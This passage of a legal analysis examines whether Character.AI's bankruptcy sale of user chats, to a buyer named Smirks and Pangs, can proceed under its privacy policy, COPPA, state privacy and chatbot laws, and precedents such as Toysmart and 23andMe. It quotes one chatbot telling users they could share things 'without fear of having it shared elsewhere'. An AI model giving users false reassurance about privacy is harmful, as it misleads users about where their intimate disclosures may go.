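Bradley argues that the system looks more protective than it is, which is why his title includes the word "theater." He doesn't blame the ombudsmen for copying sound work, since that saves money. Part of the problem is that the Code only tells a privacy ombudsman to inform the judge, while it tells the ombudsman in a hospital bankruptcy to represent the patients. *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* adds that privacy ombudsmen can't ask to join a case and can't make a buyer comply with the conditions afterwards.

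There is a reasonable case for the statute too. Bradley's companion article, *Privacy for Sale* (2023), concludes that the ombudsmen's reports place significant limits on sellers and that the system may deter some unlawful sales. When a policy is unclear, ombudsmen tend to favour the stricter conditions. Many buyers already met those conditions, perhaps because they knew an ombudsman would ask, so it is difficult to know how many deals the ombudsmen changed.

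Defenders of relying on a company's own promises argue that people want different amounts of privacy, and that enforcing what each company offered avoids imposing one standard on everyone. As Bradley explains, they also expect companies to keep their word in order to keep their customers. That expectation is weak in bankruptcy, where the seller may soon have no customers to lose. The argument about different preferences would be more convincing if people read the policies they accept.

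The power to approve a sale despite a broken promise is easier to defend. An absolute ban could force a company to delete records that its customers want a new owner to keep, and creditors would lose money. Strict conditions can have a similar effect. When the bookseller Borders went bankrupt, its ombudsman proposed that customers have to opt in before certain data went to Barnes & Noble. According to *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy*, Barnes & Noble objected that most customers would not reply, and that the ombudsman's proposals "would destroy the value of the transaction". As the buyer, it had an obvious interest in saying so, but it was probably right that most customers would not reply.

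Judges could keep this flexibility without making close review of a sale depend on the wording of the seller's privacy policy. Bradley suggests that Congress could provide for an ombudsman whenever a bankrupt company proposes to transfer consumers' data, regardless of its privacy policy, and make the seller prove that the transfer is lawful. *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* proposes that, without a new law, the U.S. Trustee could ask for an ombudsman by default and judges could use the discretion that the Celsius judge used.

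## Does Character.AI's policy prohibit the transfer?

On 27 October, Character.AI argued to the court that its policy permitted the sale, so it needed no ombudsman. The U.S. Trustee argued the same day that the court could not approve any sale of customer data without one. Two days later, 39 states and the District of Columbia adopted the Trustee's objection in full. Their own argument ran to two paragraphs, according to *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman* (Rijo, 2026).

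The company had practical reasons to resist. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* reports that it told the court it was short of cash and couldn't support a much longer sale process. Its legal argument resembled one made by 23andMe, the DNA-testing company that went bankrupt in March 2025. According to Privacy Daily's *23andMe Seeks Appointment of Data ‘Representative’ in Bankruptcy Sale* (2025), 23andMe argued that its existing privacy policies made an ombudsman unnecessary. It then proposed a "customer data representative" instead.

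### Missing permission is not a prohibition

The Trustee's main point was that the business-transfer clause lets Character.AI "disclose" information but doesn't mention selling or transferring it. Even if that is correct and the clause gives the company no permission to hand the chats to a buyer, section 363(b)(1) restricts a sale only if the policy prohibits the transfer, and a policy that neither permits nor forbids a transfer doesn't meet that test. *The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy*, by Michael St. Patrick Baxter, the ombudsman in the Borders case, also raises the case of a policy that fails to disclose a possible sale or transfer. Customers in that position have a fair complaint, but Congress didn't write the restriction to cover it.

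The objectors therefore need a prohibition elsewhere in the policy, and the best candidate is the sentence the states rely on: "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that California's office also quotes the policy's no-sale language.

That sentence makes the Trustee's point about the verb much more useful. The company must now rely on the business-transfer clause as an exception to a promise, and a right to "disclose" information is arguably not enough to excuse selling it. Each argument is fairly easy to answer alone, but together they make a respectable case that the policy prohibits this transfer.

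Character.AI's best reply is that the two passages cover different subjects. In one, the company says it doesn't trade in its users' data, and in the other it tells them what may happen if ownership of the business changes. Someone who read both would learn that a buyer might receive their information. On this view, the transfer would break no promise, so the company would not need an exception.

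### Is a sale of the business a sale of the data?

In ordinary English, the platform deal looks like a sale of personal information, because Smirks and Pangs would pay cash for assets that include users' accounts and chats. A farmer who sells a farm with its cattle has sold the cattle, even if the buyer mainly wanted the land. The no-sale sentence, as the states' offices quote it, has no exception for data transferred with a business.

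The company can answer that the buyer is paying for a working service. In its announcement after the auction, the company denied making a sale "to a data buyer", which does not rule out a sale to another kind of buyer.

A better argument for the company is that it would be a little odd if a promise to users depended on how the lawyers structured the deal. Smirks and Pangs is buying assets, so the data would pass from one company to another. If it had bought all the shares in Character Technologies instead, the same company would still hold the data, without any sale of data. In both cases, users would have a new owner reading their chats. This suggests that the sentence concerns trade in data rather than changes of ownership.

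That comparison is limited, because the Bankruptcy Code restricts sales of the data but not sales of the company's shares. Character.AI chose an asset sale, which lets the buyer leave most of the old debts and lawsuits behind. Having taken that benefit, it is in a weak position to object when the transfer is treated as a sale of assets.

The contract's single price for everything doesn't help the company much either. Federal tax law requires the buyer and seller of a business to divide the price among several classes of assets. Any amount they assigned specifically to user data would be good evidence of "monetary consideration". But the tax form might not show such an amount, because customer records fall in the same class as patents and trademarks.

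### How state privacy laws define "sell"

The legal meaning of "sell" helps Character.AI more. California's Consumer Privacy Act starts by defining the word broadly, to include renting, disclosing or transferring personal information to a third party for money or anything else of value.

The Act then makes an exception for information that a business transfers as an asset in a merger, acquisition, bankruptcy or similar deal. The exception, now in section 1798.140(ad)(2)(C) of California's Civil Code, has several conditions:

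- The third party must take control of "all or part of the business".
- It must use and share the information consistently with the Act.
- If it materially changes its use of the information in a way that conflicts with promises "made at the time of collection", it must first give consumers a prominent notice.
- The exception doesn't authorise material, retroactive changes to a privacy policy, or other changes that would break California's law against unfair and deceptive practices.

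Since January 2025, a buyer in such a deal must also respect opt-outs that consumers had already given the seller.

Smirks and Pangs would probably satisfy the control condition, because it is buying the app, the brand and the models. Whether it would use the data lawfully is harder to say before it owns any. The states complain that the buyer's contract doesn't require it to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to opt out or delete data. The company's 48-page template for bidders also lacked these requirements, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

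California law still applies to the buyer despite the gap in the contract. The exception depends on what the buyer does with the information, and the buyer can comply even if the contract never mentions the statute. If Smirks and Pangs broke the conditions, the transfer could count as a sale, and Californians should have had a chance to opt out.

Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act fits the company's wording even better. It defines a sale of personal data as an exchange "for monetary consideration" and omits California's "other valuable consideration". It also excludes a transfer in a bankruptcy or similar deal where a third party takes control of some or all of the company's assets, and does so without conditions like California's. If Character.AI's lawyers took their phrase from a law like Virginia's, that law's definition of a sale does not cover what the company is doing now.

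But these definitions govern duties under the statutes. California's exception begins with the words "for purposes of this title", so it determines whether the company owed Californians an opt-out under the Act, but not what a promise meant to someone who read it on a website.

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), the American Law Institute's influential summary of contract law, gives words their generally prevailing meaning unless the parties intended something else. It gives technical terms their technical meaning when people use them in a transaction within their technical field. Chatting with a Character.AI chatbot is not a transaction in the field of privacy law, so the ordinary meaning should count for a lot, especially on a service with millions of young users.

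"Monetary consideration" complicates this, because almost nobody uses the phrase outside legal documents. A reader who noticed it might guess that "sell" had a legal meaning as well. That technical meaning would be natural in a section of disclosures for residents of particular states, but would look more deceptive in a general statement to all users.

### Reading the promise and the clause together

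Under the *Restatement*, a judge reads the writing as a whole and gives specific terms more weight than general ones. Both rules favour Character.AI. The no-sale sentence is general, while the business-transfer clause deals specifically with mergers and sales of company assets. A judge can give both provisions a purpose by reading the clause as explaining what happens when the business is sold.

The context of "disclose" also helps the company. The clause appears under the heading "Business Transfers" and covers the closing of a deal, when a buyer normally receives what it has paid for. Privacy lawyers also use "disclose" for many ways of passing information to others. California's list of activities that can amount to a sale includes both "disclosing" and "transferring", so the two words aren't opposites.

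The objectors can reply that the company could easily have written that a buyer might receive users' accounts and chats, and that Character.AI might be paid for them. Instead it chose a mild verb and the phrase "certain information". The *Restatement* also provides that when a term has more than one reasonable meaning, a court generally prefers the one that works against the party that supplied the words. Character.AI wrote the policy, and its users had no chance to negotiate it.

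Judges tend to use that rule only after the rest of the document and its context have failed to settle the meaning. The rule also requires a second reasonable reading. The Trustee can offer one, in which the clause lets bidders inspect records but doesn't let the winner keep them. The word "closing" counts against that reading, though.

The objectors have a stronger argument about the phrase "certain information." A judge could accept that the clause lets a buyer receive some data and still doubt that it covers every intimate conversation on the service. A buyer would need login details and subscription records to keep accounts open. The chats would be useful too, because users want to continue their stories, but a reader wouldn't necessarily expect "certain information" to mean all of this data. The clause doesn't specify how to decide which information it covers, which is a reason to interpret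 it against the company.

Users might also invoke a *Restatement* rule about standard forms. It excludes a term if the company had reason to believe that customers would not have accepted the form had they known it contained that term. The rule could plausibly exclude a clause allowing the sale of someone's conversations with a chatbot playing a therapist. However, courts have applied it mainly in insurance disputes, and business-transfer clauses are common enough that Character.AI could argue this one is unsurprising.

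These rules are for contracts, and courts have disagreed about whether a privacy policy is a contract. Under section 363(b)(1), the question is whether the company disclosed a policy prohibiting the transfer, and that policy need not be a contract. A judge would therefore use the contract rules only as aids to reading the policy. The judge might prefer to consider what an ordinary customer would have understood, which would help the states.

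Character.AI has the somewhat better argument on the quoted wording. The policy says that users' information may go to someone else in connection with a sale of company assets, so it is hard to read it as clearly prohibiting the transfer. The company's argument is weakest for the chats themselves, because the wording is vague and the material is sensitive.

Smalley reports that the Trustee wanted an ombudsman to check whether selling such material, including anything users "would reasonably expect to be private", was consistent with the policy and with users' opt-outs. The opt-outs could matter even if the policy permits the transfer for most users, because the company may have agreed not to transfer the data of those who opted out.

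### Can a later policy bind earlier users?

The analysis so far assumes that the policy of 1 July 2026 applies to everyone, as the petition-date rule suggests. But in enforcing consumer-protection law, the FTC looks at what a company promised when it collected the data.

The leading example is its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme. Gateway had told customers it would not sell, rent or loan their personal information to third parties without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting that information, including the age ranges and sex of customers' children, to marketers anyway. A couple of months later it revised its policy to allow this, and applied the new terms to information it had collected under the old ones.

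The FTC alleged that the original promise was deceptive because Gateway had broken it. It also alleged that applying the new policy to old data was an unfair practice in itself. In the settlement, Gateway agreed not to share the old data without customers' express consent, and to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. Howard Beales, then head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, compared Gateway's conduct to changing the rules after the game was over.

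The agency has kept this position. Its 2012 report *Protecting Consumer Privacy in an Era of Rapid Change* told companies to get "affirmative express consent" before using data in a way materially different from what they had claimed when collecting it. In 2023 the FTC brought a similar unfairness claim against 1Health.io, a DNA-testing company that had expanded the range of businesses it might share customers' data with. In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly rewriting their terms to permit more data sharing or AI training could be unfair or deceptive.

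Gateway and 1Health.io both settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory in either case, and the settlements don't bind Character.AI. But the theory is sensible, because without it a company could collect information under a generous promise and then withdraw the promise. The FTC still lets companies change their policies for data they collect later.

How much this helps users depends on when they typed their messages. The August 2025 version already had the transfer clause, so for chats after that date, the July update probably didn't create the company's right to disclose data in a sale. The Trustee's suspicion about the timing would matter more if the update removed something, such as the no-sale sentence. Under the FTC's approach, the company would still be bound by that sentence for data it collected before deleting it.

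Whether Character.AI can transfer older chats depends on its policies from before August 2025. If those policies had a comparable transfer clause, the later versions changed little. If one of them promised not to transfer data, the case would resemble *Gateway*, and the company would need express consent from the users covered by that promise. If the earlier policies didn't mention a sale of the business, the answer is less clear, because the company would have added a permission without contradicting an earlier promise. The FTC would probably ask whether the addition would have affected users' choices.

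A single account may contain conversations from all of these periods. The company could presumably separate them by date, but a buyer would then receive characters with partial memories.

The message that Character.AI sent users about its August 2025 terms might be enough to cover data it collected afterwards. The FTC expects more for data collected earlier, normally a clear act of agreement. Ignoring a pop-up and continuing to chat doesn't count as agreement. Someone who deleted the app in 2024 may not even have seen the message.

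Before the bankruptcy, at least one attorney general was already pursuing Character.AI over alleged retroactive changes in its use of data. Kentucky's lawsuit alleges that the company engaged in unfair or deceptive practices by "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its language model, according to *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, the law firm FKKS's account of the complaint. The allegation is unproven and concerns training, not a sale.

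On a literal reading of the Bankruptcy Code, the July policy determines whether the sale restriction applies, even to a chat from 2023, but it doesn't settle whether selling that chat would be unfair or deceptive under consumer-protection law.

### The dispute over the ombudsman

At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Shannon indicated that he would overrule the objections to the auction rules. He didn't require the company to engage an ombudsman but "strongly encourage[d]" it to consider doing so, according to a summary from the legal news service MLex quoted in *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*.

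He may have thought the request was early. Bot Mutiny reports that Disney was the only buyer with a signed contract, and that even the Trustee accepted that Disney's deal didn't appear to include any PII. The Trustee was concerned that the company was also offering its other assets, including the platform and its customer data. The 39 states and the District of Columbia complained that the sale motion hadn't made this "readily apparent".

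The company's draft order, submitted on 3 November, would have denied the remaining objections to the bidding process "on the merits with prejudice", Rijo reports. That phrase normally prevents a party from making the same objection again. Judge Shannon entered the bidding order the next day. The dispute that day was over the rules for an auction, and the company had not yet named a buyer for the platform, so the order was not a decision that the privacy policy permits the sale of chats.

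By 18 November, the judge had ordered the appointment of an ombudsman. Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*, a press release from the office of Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, writes that the court did so "at the urging of" Rayfield and the other states. This gives Oregon a bit too much credit, since the Trustee had made the formal request first. But on 14 October, before the Trustee objected, the states had reserved the right to seek an ombudsman.

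According to the release, the order covers sales of users' accounts, chats and other sensitive data, and sales of the company's AI assets and the running of the platform. Jones reports that the Trustee selected Lucy L. Thomson, a data-privacy expert, and filed the notice of her appointment on 18 November as document 182 in the case. (The Oregon release spells her name "Thompson".) Thomson had also been the ombudsman in the Celsius bankruptcy, where the company likewise argued that its policy allowed the sale.

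She was appointed 15 days before the hearing then set for 3 December, ahead of the seven-day deadline. North Carolina's attorney general said the ombudsman would file reports identifying privacy problems and proposing protections before any assets were sold, according to Bot Mutiny. She may see personal data in this work, but section 332 forbids her to disclose it, as the legal-reference site PolicyRisk explains.

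Judge Shannon's order to appoint an ombudsman could be read as implying a finding that the policy prohibits the transfer, because section 332 requires an ombudsman only for a sale that breaks a promise in the policy.

That inference is weak because Character.AI was already negotiating with the Trustee over an appointment, and an agreed appointment would not require a ruling on the policy. The review also covers much more than PII, so it looks more like a result of negotiation or the judge's discretion than a strict application of section 332.

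The states' own announcements also suggest that the judge did not rule that their reading of the policy was correct. Oregon and North Carolina both presented the order as a success, but neither claimed such a ruling, which would have been far bigger news than the appointment of an adviser. When the states' offices publicised their objection to the platform sale on 24 November, they quoted the policy's no-sale sentence but no ruling on what it meant.

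The order therefore almost certainly did not decide whether the policy prohibits the sale. The company most likely agreed to the ombudsman, or at least stopped resisting, without giving up its argument that the policy permits the sale.

Judge Shannon may not need to answer the question at the December hearing either. Because an ombudsman is in place and a hearing is scheduled, he could assume that the policy prohibits the transfer and consider the sale under paragraph (B). He wouldn't have to decide what "disclose" means, but he would have to make the special finding about nonbankruptcy law.

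## Could other laws stop the sale even if the policy allows it?

The states would still have a case if Judge Shannon decided that the privacy policy permits the sale. "State law bars the Debtor from selling Character.AI users' personal information," they wrote in the November filing that Hong quotes, and they applied this particularly to sensitive chats and to chats that users wrote as minors. They added that the platform couldn't be sold without the safeguards that consumer-protection and companion-chatbot laws require. The safeguards argument is easier for a judge to accept because it would let a sale go ahead with conditions, whereas the argument about personal information would keep conversations out of the sale.

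### Deceptive and unfair practices

Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and many states interpret theirs in line with the FTC's standard. A company breaks that standard if what it says or leaves out is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that affects their decisions. The state doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that the statement was part of a contract. These laws protect consumers of any age.

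A company violates laws against deception when it acts contrary to what it told people, so a change of owner isn't a violation by itself. This argument therefore depends on a promise, but the promise can come from outside the privacy policy. A chatbot quoted in the U.S. Trustee's filing invited users to share "without fear of having it shared elsewhere", according to Smalley. That reply could be some of the states' best evidence in a deception case. The FTC has long held that fine print doesn't cure a misleading impression left by a more prominent claim, and it judges a claim aimed at teenagers by how teenagers would understand it. The business-transfer clause is therefore a weaker defence under these laws than under the Bankruptcy Code.

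Character.AI can reply that a user whose chats stay on the same service has lost very little. In *Privacy for Sale*, Bradley likens a sale to a "qualified buyer" to a sale of shares, and the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri quotes the passage in a footnote to *In re 23andMe Holding Co*. The states in that case hadn't raised a deception argument, so the judge didn't rule on one. The comparison is fair if the buyer runs the same business and keeps the old privacy promises. Smirks and Pangs would run the same business, but the attorneys general complain that nothing in its contract ensures it will keep the promises.

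The same state laws usually also ban unfair practices, even when no promise was broken. Under the FTC's test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The states could argue that handing over a suicidal teenager's conversations with no limits on their use meets that test, even if the policy allowed it. This would be harder to argue because the injury hasn't happened yet. The company would also point out that users can delete their accounts, though that doesn't help someone who has lost their password.

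The states' claim that the chatbot service "appears to violate" these laws concerns how the service treats its users, including the sexual conversations and the characters posing as doctors. If the claim is true, Character.AI may owe penalties and a buyer should change how the service works, but that would not by itself make it illegal to transfer the records.

### Children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law, requires an online service to get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects, uses or discloses personal information from a child under 13. The law applies if the service is directed at children or actually knows that the user is under 13. The FTC writes the detailed rule, and state attorneys general can also sue under it. A company can violate COPPA even if it never made a promise about data, so this argument would hold even if Character.AI's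 reading of its policy were right.

COPPA doesn't cover all of the 2.1 million minors, because it protects only children under 13. Character.AI required American users to be at least that old, so most people who registered as minors were presumably teenagers. The company can say that it didn't know about younger children who gave a false age. The states might answer that staff learned some users' ages from the chats, or that the service was directed at children, which would make the company's ignorance a much weaker excuse.

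Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, accusing it of breaking rules of this kind. *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), a Bloomberg Government article by lawyers at the firm O'Melveny, describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Jones reports that, according to the suit, the company failed to get verifiable parental consent for children under 13, then used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealed that it did so.

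According to FKKS, Kentucky accuses the company of violating the state's consumer-protection act by concealing "material facts" about its collection and use of children's data. Kentucky also alleges, under the Kentucky Consumer Data Protection Act, that the company failed to set up age gates, obtain parental consent or verify identities. That act took effect only in January 2026, so it covers little of the period when children wrote the chats now for sale. The state is seeking a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits.

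These are all allegations, though Character.AI does acknowledge, in training documentation that Jones cites, that it trains its models on users' interactions and that the data may contain personal information. Kentucky still has to prove that the company did this with young children's data, secretly and without consent.

### Is a new owner a third party?

COPPA has no clear rule for a company that sells its whole service. The FTC's rule defines disclosure as releasing a child's information in identifiable form for any purpose. It exempts releases to firms that support the service's internal operations, but has no exception for a buyer of the business. Under a literal reading, giving Smirks and Pangs a nine-year-old's account is a disclosure that requires the parent's consent.

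Character.AI would have a decent answer. The rule doesn't count a service's operator or its support firms as third parties, and Smirks and Pangs would become the operator when the sale closed. Since 2025, the rule has required separate parental consent for many disclosures to third parties, but not for those that are "integral" to the service. The company could argue that the transfer is integral because it keeps the service open.

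When the FTC issued the original rule in 1999, it gave the example of a toy company that merges with a pharmaceutical company and wants to use children's information to market diet pills. The new business would need fresh consent from parents because it would be using the data for something materially different. By that reasoning, a buyer that ran the same chatbots in the same way probably wouldn't need to ask parents again.

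But the toy company had valid consent from parents. If Kentucky is right that Character.AI never obtained it, the debate about successors hardly matters, because the company would be selling data it had no right to collect and would have no consent to pass on to a new operator.

The company has since offered to exclude under-18 users' accounts and data from the transfer. This deals with much of the COPPA argument, at least for children whose age the company recorded correctly. The states' wording is broader, because it covers chats that "were created when they were minors". Someone who told a chatbot about self-harm at 16, in 2023, is an adult now, so an exclusion based on current age would leave that conversation in the sale. There may be many such conversations, since Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop minors from having open-ended chats, and its teenage users have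 aged since then.

Excluding accounts also doesn't remove anything from the AI models, which are part of the platform sale. Jones reports that the states asked Judge Shannon to exclude models trained on the sensitive data, citing two FTC cases. In 2022, WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy data they collected from children under 13 through a weight-loss programme, along with any models or algorithms built with it. Everalbum, a photo app, had to destroy models and algorithms it built with users' biometric information.

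Those orders are good evidence that regulators consider deletion a normal remedy. But both companies agreed to them in FTC settlements, after an investigation into how each had obtained its data. Judge Shannon has no comparable findings about Character.AI, and a chatbot service without its models isn't worth $32 million. He is more likely to ask what the training records show than to remove the models from the deal.

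### Teenagers' chats and sensitive chats

State privacy statutes protect more people. By March 2025, 19 states had passed comprehensive privacy laws, which give residents rights over most of the personal data companies hold about them. Several restrict the sale of minors' data. California requires a company to get opt-in consent before selling the data of someone it knows is under 16. A parent must give that consent if the child is under 13; otherwise, the teenager must. Maryland forbids selling the data of people the company knew or should have known were under 18, and it bans the sale of sensitive data outright.

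The definition of a sale limits how much these provisions help the states. Maryland's definition excludes data that passes to a new owner in a merger or bankruptcy, much as California's excludes a qualifying transfer of a business. Washington's My Health My Data Act, one of the strictest American laws on health information, makes a similar exception if the transaction complies with the rest of the act. Legislators evidently expected companies to be sold and didn't want to require every customer's permission each time.

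The rules on handling sensitive data are more promising for the states. Virginia's privacy act requires consent before a company "processes" sensitive data, and processing includes disclosing it. The exception for business transfers is part of the definition of a sale, so it doesn't obviously apply to the consent requirement. If it doesn't apply, Character.AI needs consent to hand over a Virginian's sensitive chats even though the handover isn't legally a sale. These statutes define consent as a clear and informed act of agreement, which is hard to show with a clause about disclosing "certain information".

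The company could respond that users agreed to the processing by choosing to type such things into a chatbot, and that moving the records lets it provide the service they asked for. Few courts have interpreted these statutes, partly because most allow only the attorney general to sue, so neither side can be very confident.

Virginia's definition of sensitive data would also be hard to apply. It covers information revealing a mental or physical health diagnosis, as well as matters such as religious belief and sexual orientation. A message saying "my doctor says I have bipolar disorder" qualifies, but one about feeling hopeless may not. Connecticut's law is broader because it covers health conditions as well as diagnoses. A user who spends a month playing a depressed fictional character has revealed nothing about anyone's health, but software scanning for sensitive material might flag those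 chats anyway.

These consent rules apply whether or not Character.AI made a promise, and even a few of them could disrupt the deal. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the original Smirks and Pangs contract called for a court order transferring the chats without asking users for consent again. If the winning contract contains the same condition, a ruling that some users must opt in would let the buyer renegotiate or withdraw.

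### The chatbot laws

California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut have chatbot safety laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the California Attorney General's release. California and New York already regulate companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a social relationship with the user. Since January 2026, California has required operators to tell users that the chatbot isn't human when they might otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. New York has had similar requirements since November 2025.

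Chatbot laws like these protect people while they use a chatbot. A change of owner doesn't trigger them, and an operator has to comply whether or not it promised anything about privacy. The states seem to accept this. In the passage Hong quotes, they use the chatbot laws to demand safeguards for the platform and other state laws to keep the personal information out of the sale.

The timing also makes it hard to use the new laws to block the sale. The company expects to close on or about 31 December, one day before the laws take effect, and a transfer on that date can't violate them. The laws are still a good reason to question the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, at the hearing. It would take over a service with millions of users and, almost immediately, new legal duties in four states. A judge could reasonably ask whether it had prepared for them.

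### How these laws reach a bankruptcy judge

Calli Schroeder, senior counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, called bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge" in a comment reproduced in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. This is a fair description of what companies hope for, but it is too pessimistic as a statement of law.

If Judge Shannon treats the policy as prohibiting the transfer, section 363(b)(1) lets him approve the sale only after finding that nobody has shown it would violate state or federal nonbankruptcy law. The U.S. Trustee wanted the ombudsman to examine compliance with applicable law as well as with the policy, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed* (2026). Congress didn't define how much proof counts as a "showing". Kentucky's complaint alone shouldn't be enough, because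 a complaint is only an accusation, but company records of users under 13 with no parental consent on file probably would be.

If the judge decides that the policy permits the transfer, he doesn't have to make that finding. The states can then rely on the older principle that a bankrupt company can't use its power to sell property to escape a law restricting the transfer of that property. In *Integrated Solutions v. Service Support Specialties* (1997), a bankruptcy trustee had sold legal claims that New Jersey law didn't allow their owner to assign. The Third Circuit held that the Bankruptcy Code didn't override the state's rule. That court hears appeals from Delaware, so Judge Shannon must follow its decisions.

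The Missouri bankruptcy court applied the same principle to customer data in 2025, when 23andMe argued that a permissive privacy policy freed it from state restrictions. The judge cited the House committee report on the 2005 privacy amendment, which described the amendment as not preempting other law. His ruling doesn't bind a Delaware court, but his reading of the statute is sensible, because otherwise a company could exempt itself from state law by writing a loose enough privacy policy.

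This principle helps the states most with rules that restrict a transfer, such as COPPA's consent requirement and the state rules on sensitive data. It helps less with the chatbot laws, because those regulate how someone runs a service. It also has an express limit in section 363(l), which lets a bankrupt company ignore a law that would take away its property for being insolvent or filing for bankruptcy. That limit doesn't cover the laws the states rely on, because they apply to solvent companies too.

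Character.AI's known arguments don't address any of this. It argues that the policy permits the transfer, but that answers only the claim that it broke a promise. As of 26 November, Bot Mutiny had found no reply to the November objection. The closest thing to a reply is probably the offer to exclude minors' data.

### The duty to follow state law

The states could also invoke 28 U.S.C. 959(b), a federal statute outside the Bankruptcy Code. It requires a company in Chapter 11 to "manage and operate" the property it holds according to the valid laws of the state where the property is. In the 23andMe case, California, Tennessee and Texas argued that this duty barred a sale that would break state law.

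The judge rejected the argument. He had already decided that the sale didn't break state law, and he added that managing property is different from selling it outside the ordinary course of business under section 363. He cited a 1993 bankruptcy decision, which held that the duty doesn't apply to a company that is liquidating its business, and a 1994 decision, which described the duty as a limit on how a company conducts its ordinary business.

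Character.AI's own *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* supports that answer, because it describes a disposal of "all or substantially all" of the company's assets, which is far outside ordinary business. The states could respond that the business isn't liquidating in any sense a user would recognise. Colin Adams, the chief executive, said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that the platform would "continue to operate under new ownership". But 23andMe's business was also going to continue, and that made no difference in its case.

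The states can find some support in the Supreme Court's decision in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). A bankruptcy trustee wanted to abandon a site contaminated with toxic waste oil, in violation of state law. The Court accepted that section 959(b) didn't directly cover abandoning property, but treated it as evidence that Congress hadn't meant bankruptcy to override every state law. It refused to let trustees abandon property in violation of laws that protect the public from identified hazards. The case involved toxic waste rather than chats, and the Court was worried about immediate danger to public health, so the decision supports the states' general position better than it supports a ban on this particular sale.

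Losing on section 959(b) would do the states fairly little harm, because *Integrated Solutions* already gives them a better argument if a law forbids the transfer. The section's duty to obey state law is more useful before closing, when Character.AI is undoubtedly still operating the service. Until the buyer takes over, the company must obey state laws on deletion requests, consumer protection and companion chatbots. If the closing is delayed into January, the new chatbot laws will also apply to Character.AI.

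### Selling free and clear

The company could still rely on section 363(f), which lets it sell property free and clear of other people's interests in it if one of five conditions holds. For example, the person with the interest may consent, or there may be a genuine dispute about whether the interest is valid. The Third Circuit reads "interest" broadly. In 2003 it let American Airlines buy the assets of Trans World Airlines free of employees' discrimination claims, even though those claims weren't attached to any particular aeroplane.

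On that reading, claims over Character.AI's past conduct would probably stay with the bankrupt company. If Kentucky wins penalties for how the company collected children's data, it will most likely have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, alongside the company's other creditors.

Section 363(f) doesn't make an unlawful transfer lawful, though. It governs what a buyer receives once the court has approved a sale, and it doesn't protect the buyer from liability for its own conduct after closing. A parent's right to refuse consent isn't a debt that stays with the company when the data is sold. A company lawyer might argue that users' privacy rights are "interests" in the chats, and that the sale would wipe out those interests. The states could reply, with good reason, that COPPA and the consent rules limit what anyone may do with the data, so they would bind the buyer too.

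Which claims survive the sale depends partly on the wording of the sale order. In 2025 a group of states asked a Texas bankruptcy judge to ensure that consumer-protection claims tied to the assets of Solar Mosaic, a lender for home solar panels, would survive the sale of those assets (Cameron, 2025, *States Want Consumer Claims Saved In Solar Mosaic Sale*). Section 363(o) of the Bankruptcy Code preserves certain of borrowers' claims and defences when a bankrupt company sells consumer loans. Congress wrote no such protection for people whose conversations are sold, so anything similar for Character.AI's users would have to come from Judge Shannon's order or from a deal between the states and the buyer.

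## What happened when other bankrupt companies had made privacy promises?

State attorneys general have made deals like that before. Judge Shannon himself approved one in 2015, after the electronics chain RadioShack tried to sell its customer list. There were similar fights over the online toy shop Toysmart in 2000 and, on a much bigger scale, the DNA-testing company 23andMe in 2025. Toysmart's promise was the strictest, while 23andMe's policy explicitly allowed a sale.

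### Toysmart (2000)

Toysmart sold educational toys from Waltham, Massachusetts, and Disney owned 60 per cent of it. From September 1999, its privacy policy said that customers' personal information "is never shared with a third party". When the FTC announced its lawsuit against Toysmart, it quoted that line and a second passage telling customers to "rest assured" about this. Neither passage makes an exception for a sale of the business. The company held customers' names, addresses, billing details and shopping preferences, as well as family profiles with children's names and birth dates.

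On 22 May 2000 Toysmart announced that it was closing, and it offered its customer list for sale. TRUSTe, a non-profit that had licensed Toysmart to display its privacy seal, alerted the FTC. Creditors forced the company into bankruptcy in June. On 10 July the FTC sued to stop the sale, arguing that Toysmart had deceived customers by promising never to share their information and then offering it to buyers. The commissioners approved the suit unanimously.

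Later that month the FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 for a settlement that would let Toysmart sell the list, but only together with the whole website and only to a "Qualified Buyer". The FTC defined this as a company in a related market that agreed to be Toysmart's successor for the customer information. The buyer would have to follow the old privacy statement and get customers' opt-in consent before using their existing data in new ways. If the court approved neither such a sale nor a reorganisation plan within a year, Toysmart had to destroy the list. It also had to immediately delete anything it had collected from young children in violation of COPPA, which the FTC was enforcing for the first time.

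Orson Swindle, one of the two commissioners who voted no, accepted that these terms were much better than an open auction but still opposed any sale to a third party "because 'never' really means never". The other, Sheila Anthony, thought that choosing a similar company as the buyer was a poor substitute for asking the customers. Swindle's reading of the promise is hard to fault, but the majority's position makes more sense as a remedy, because customers lose fairly little if a similar business takes over under the same rules.

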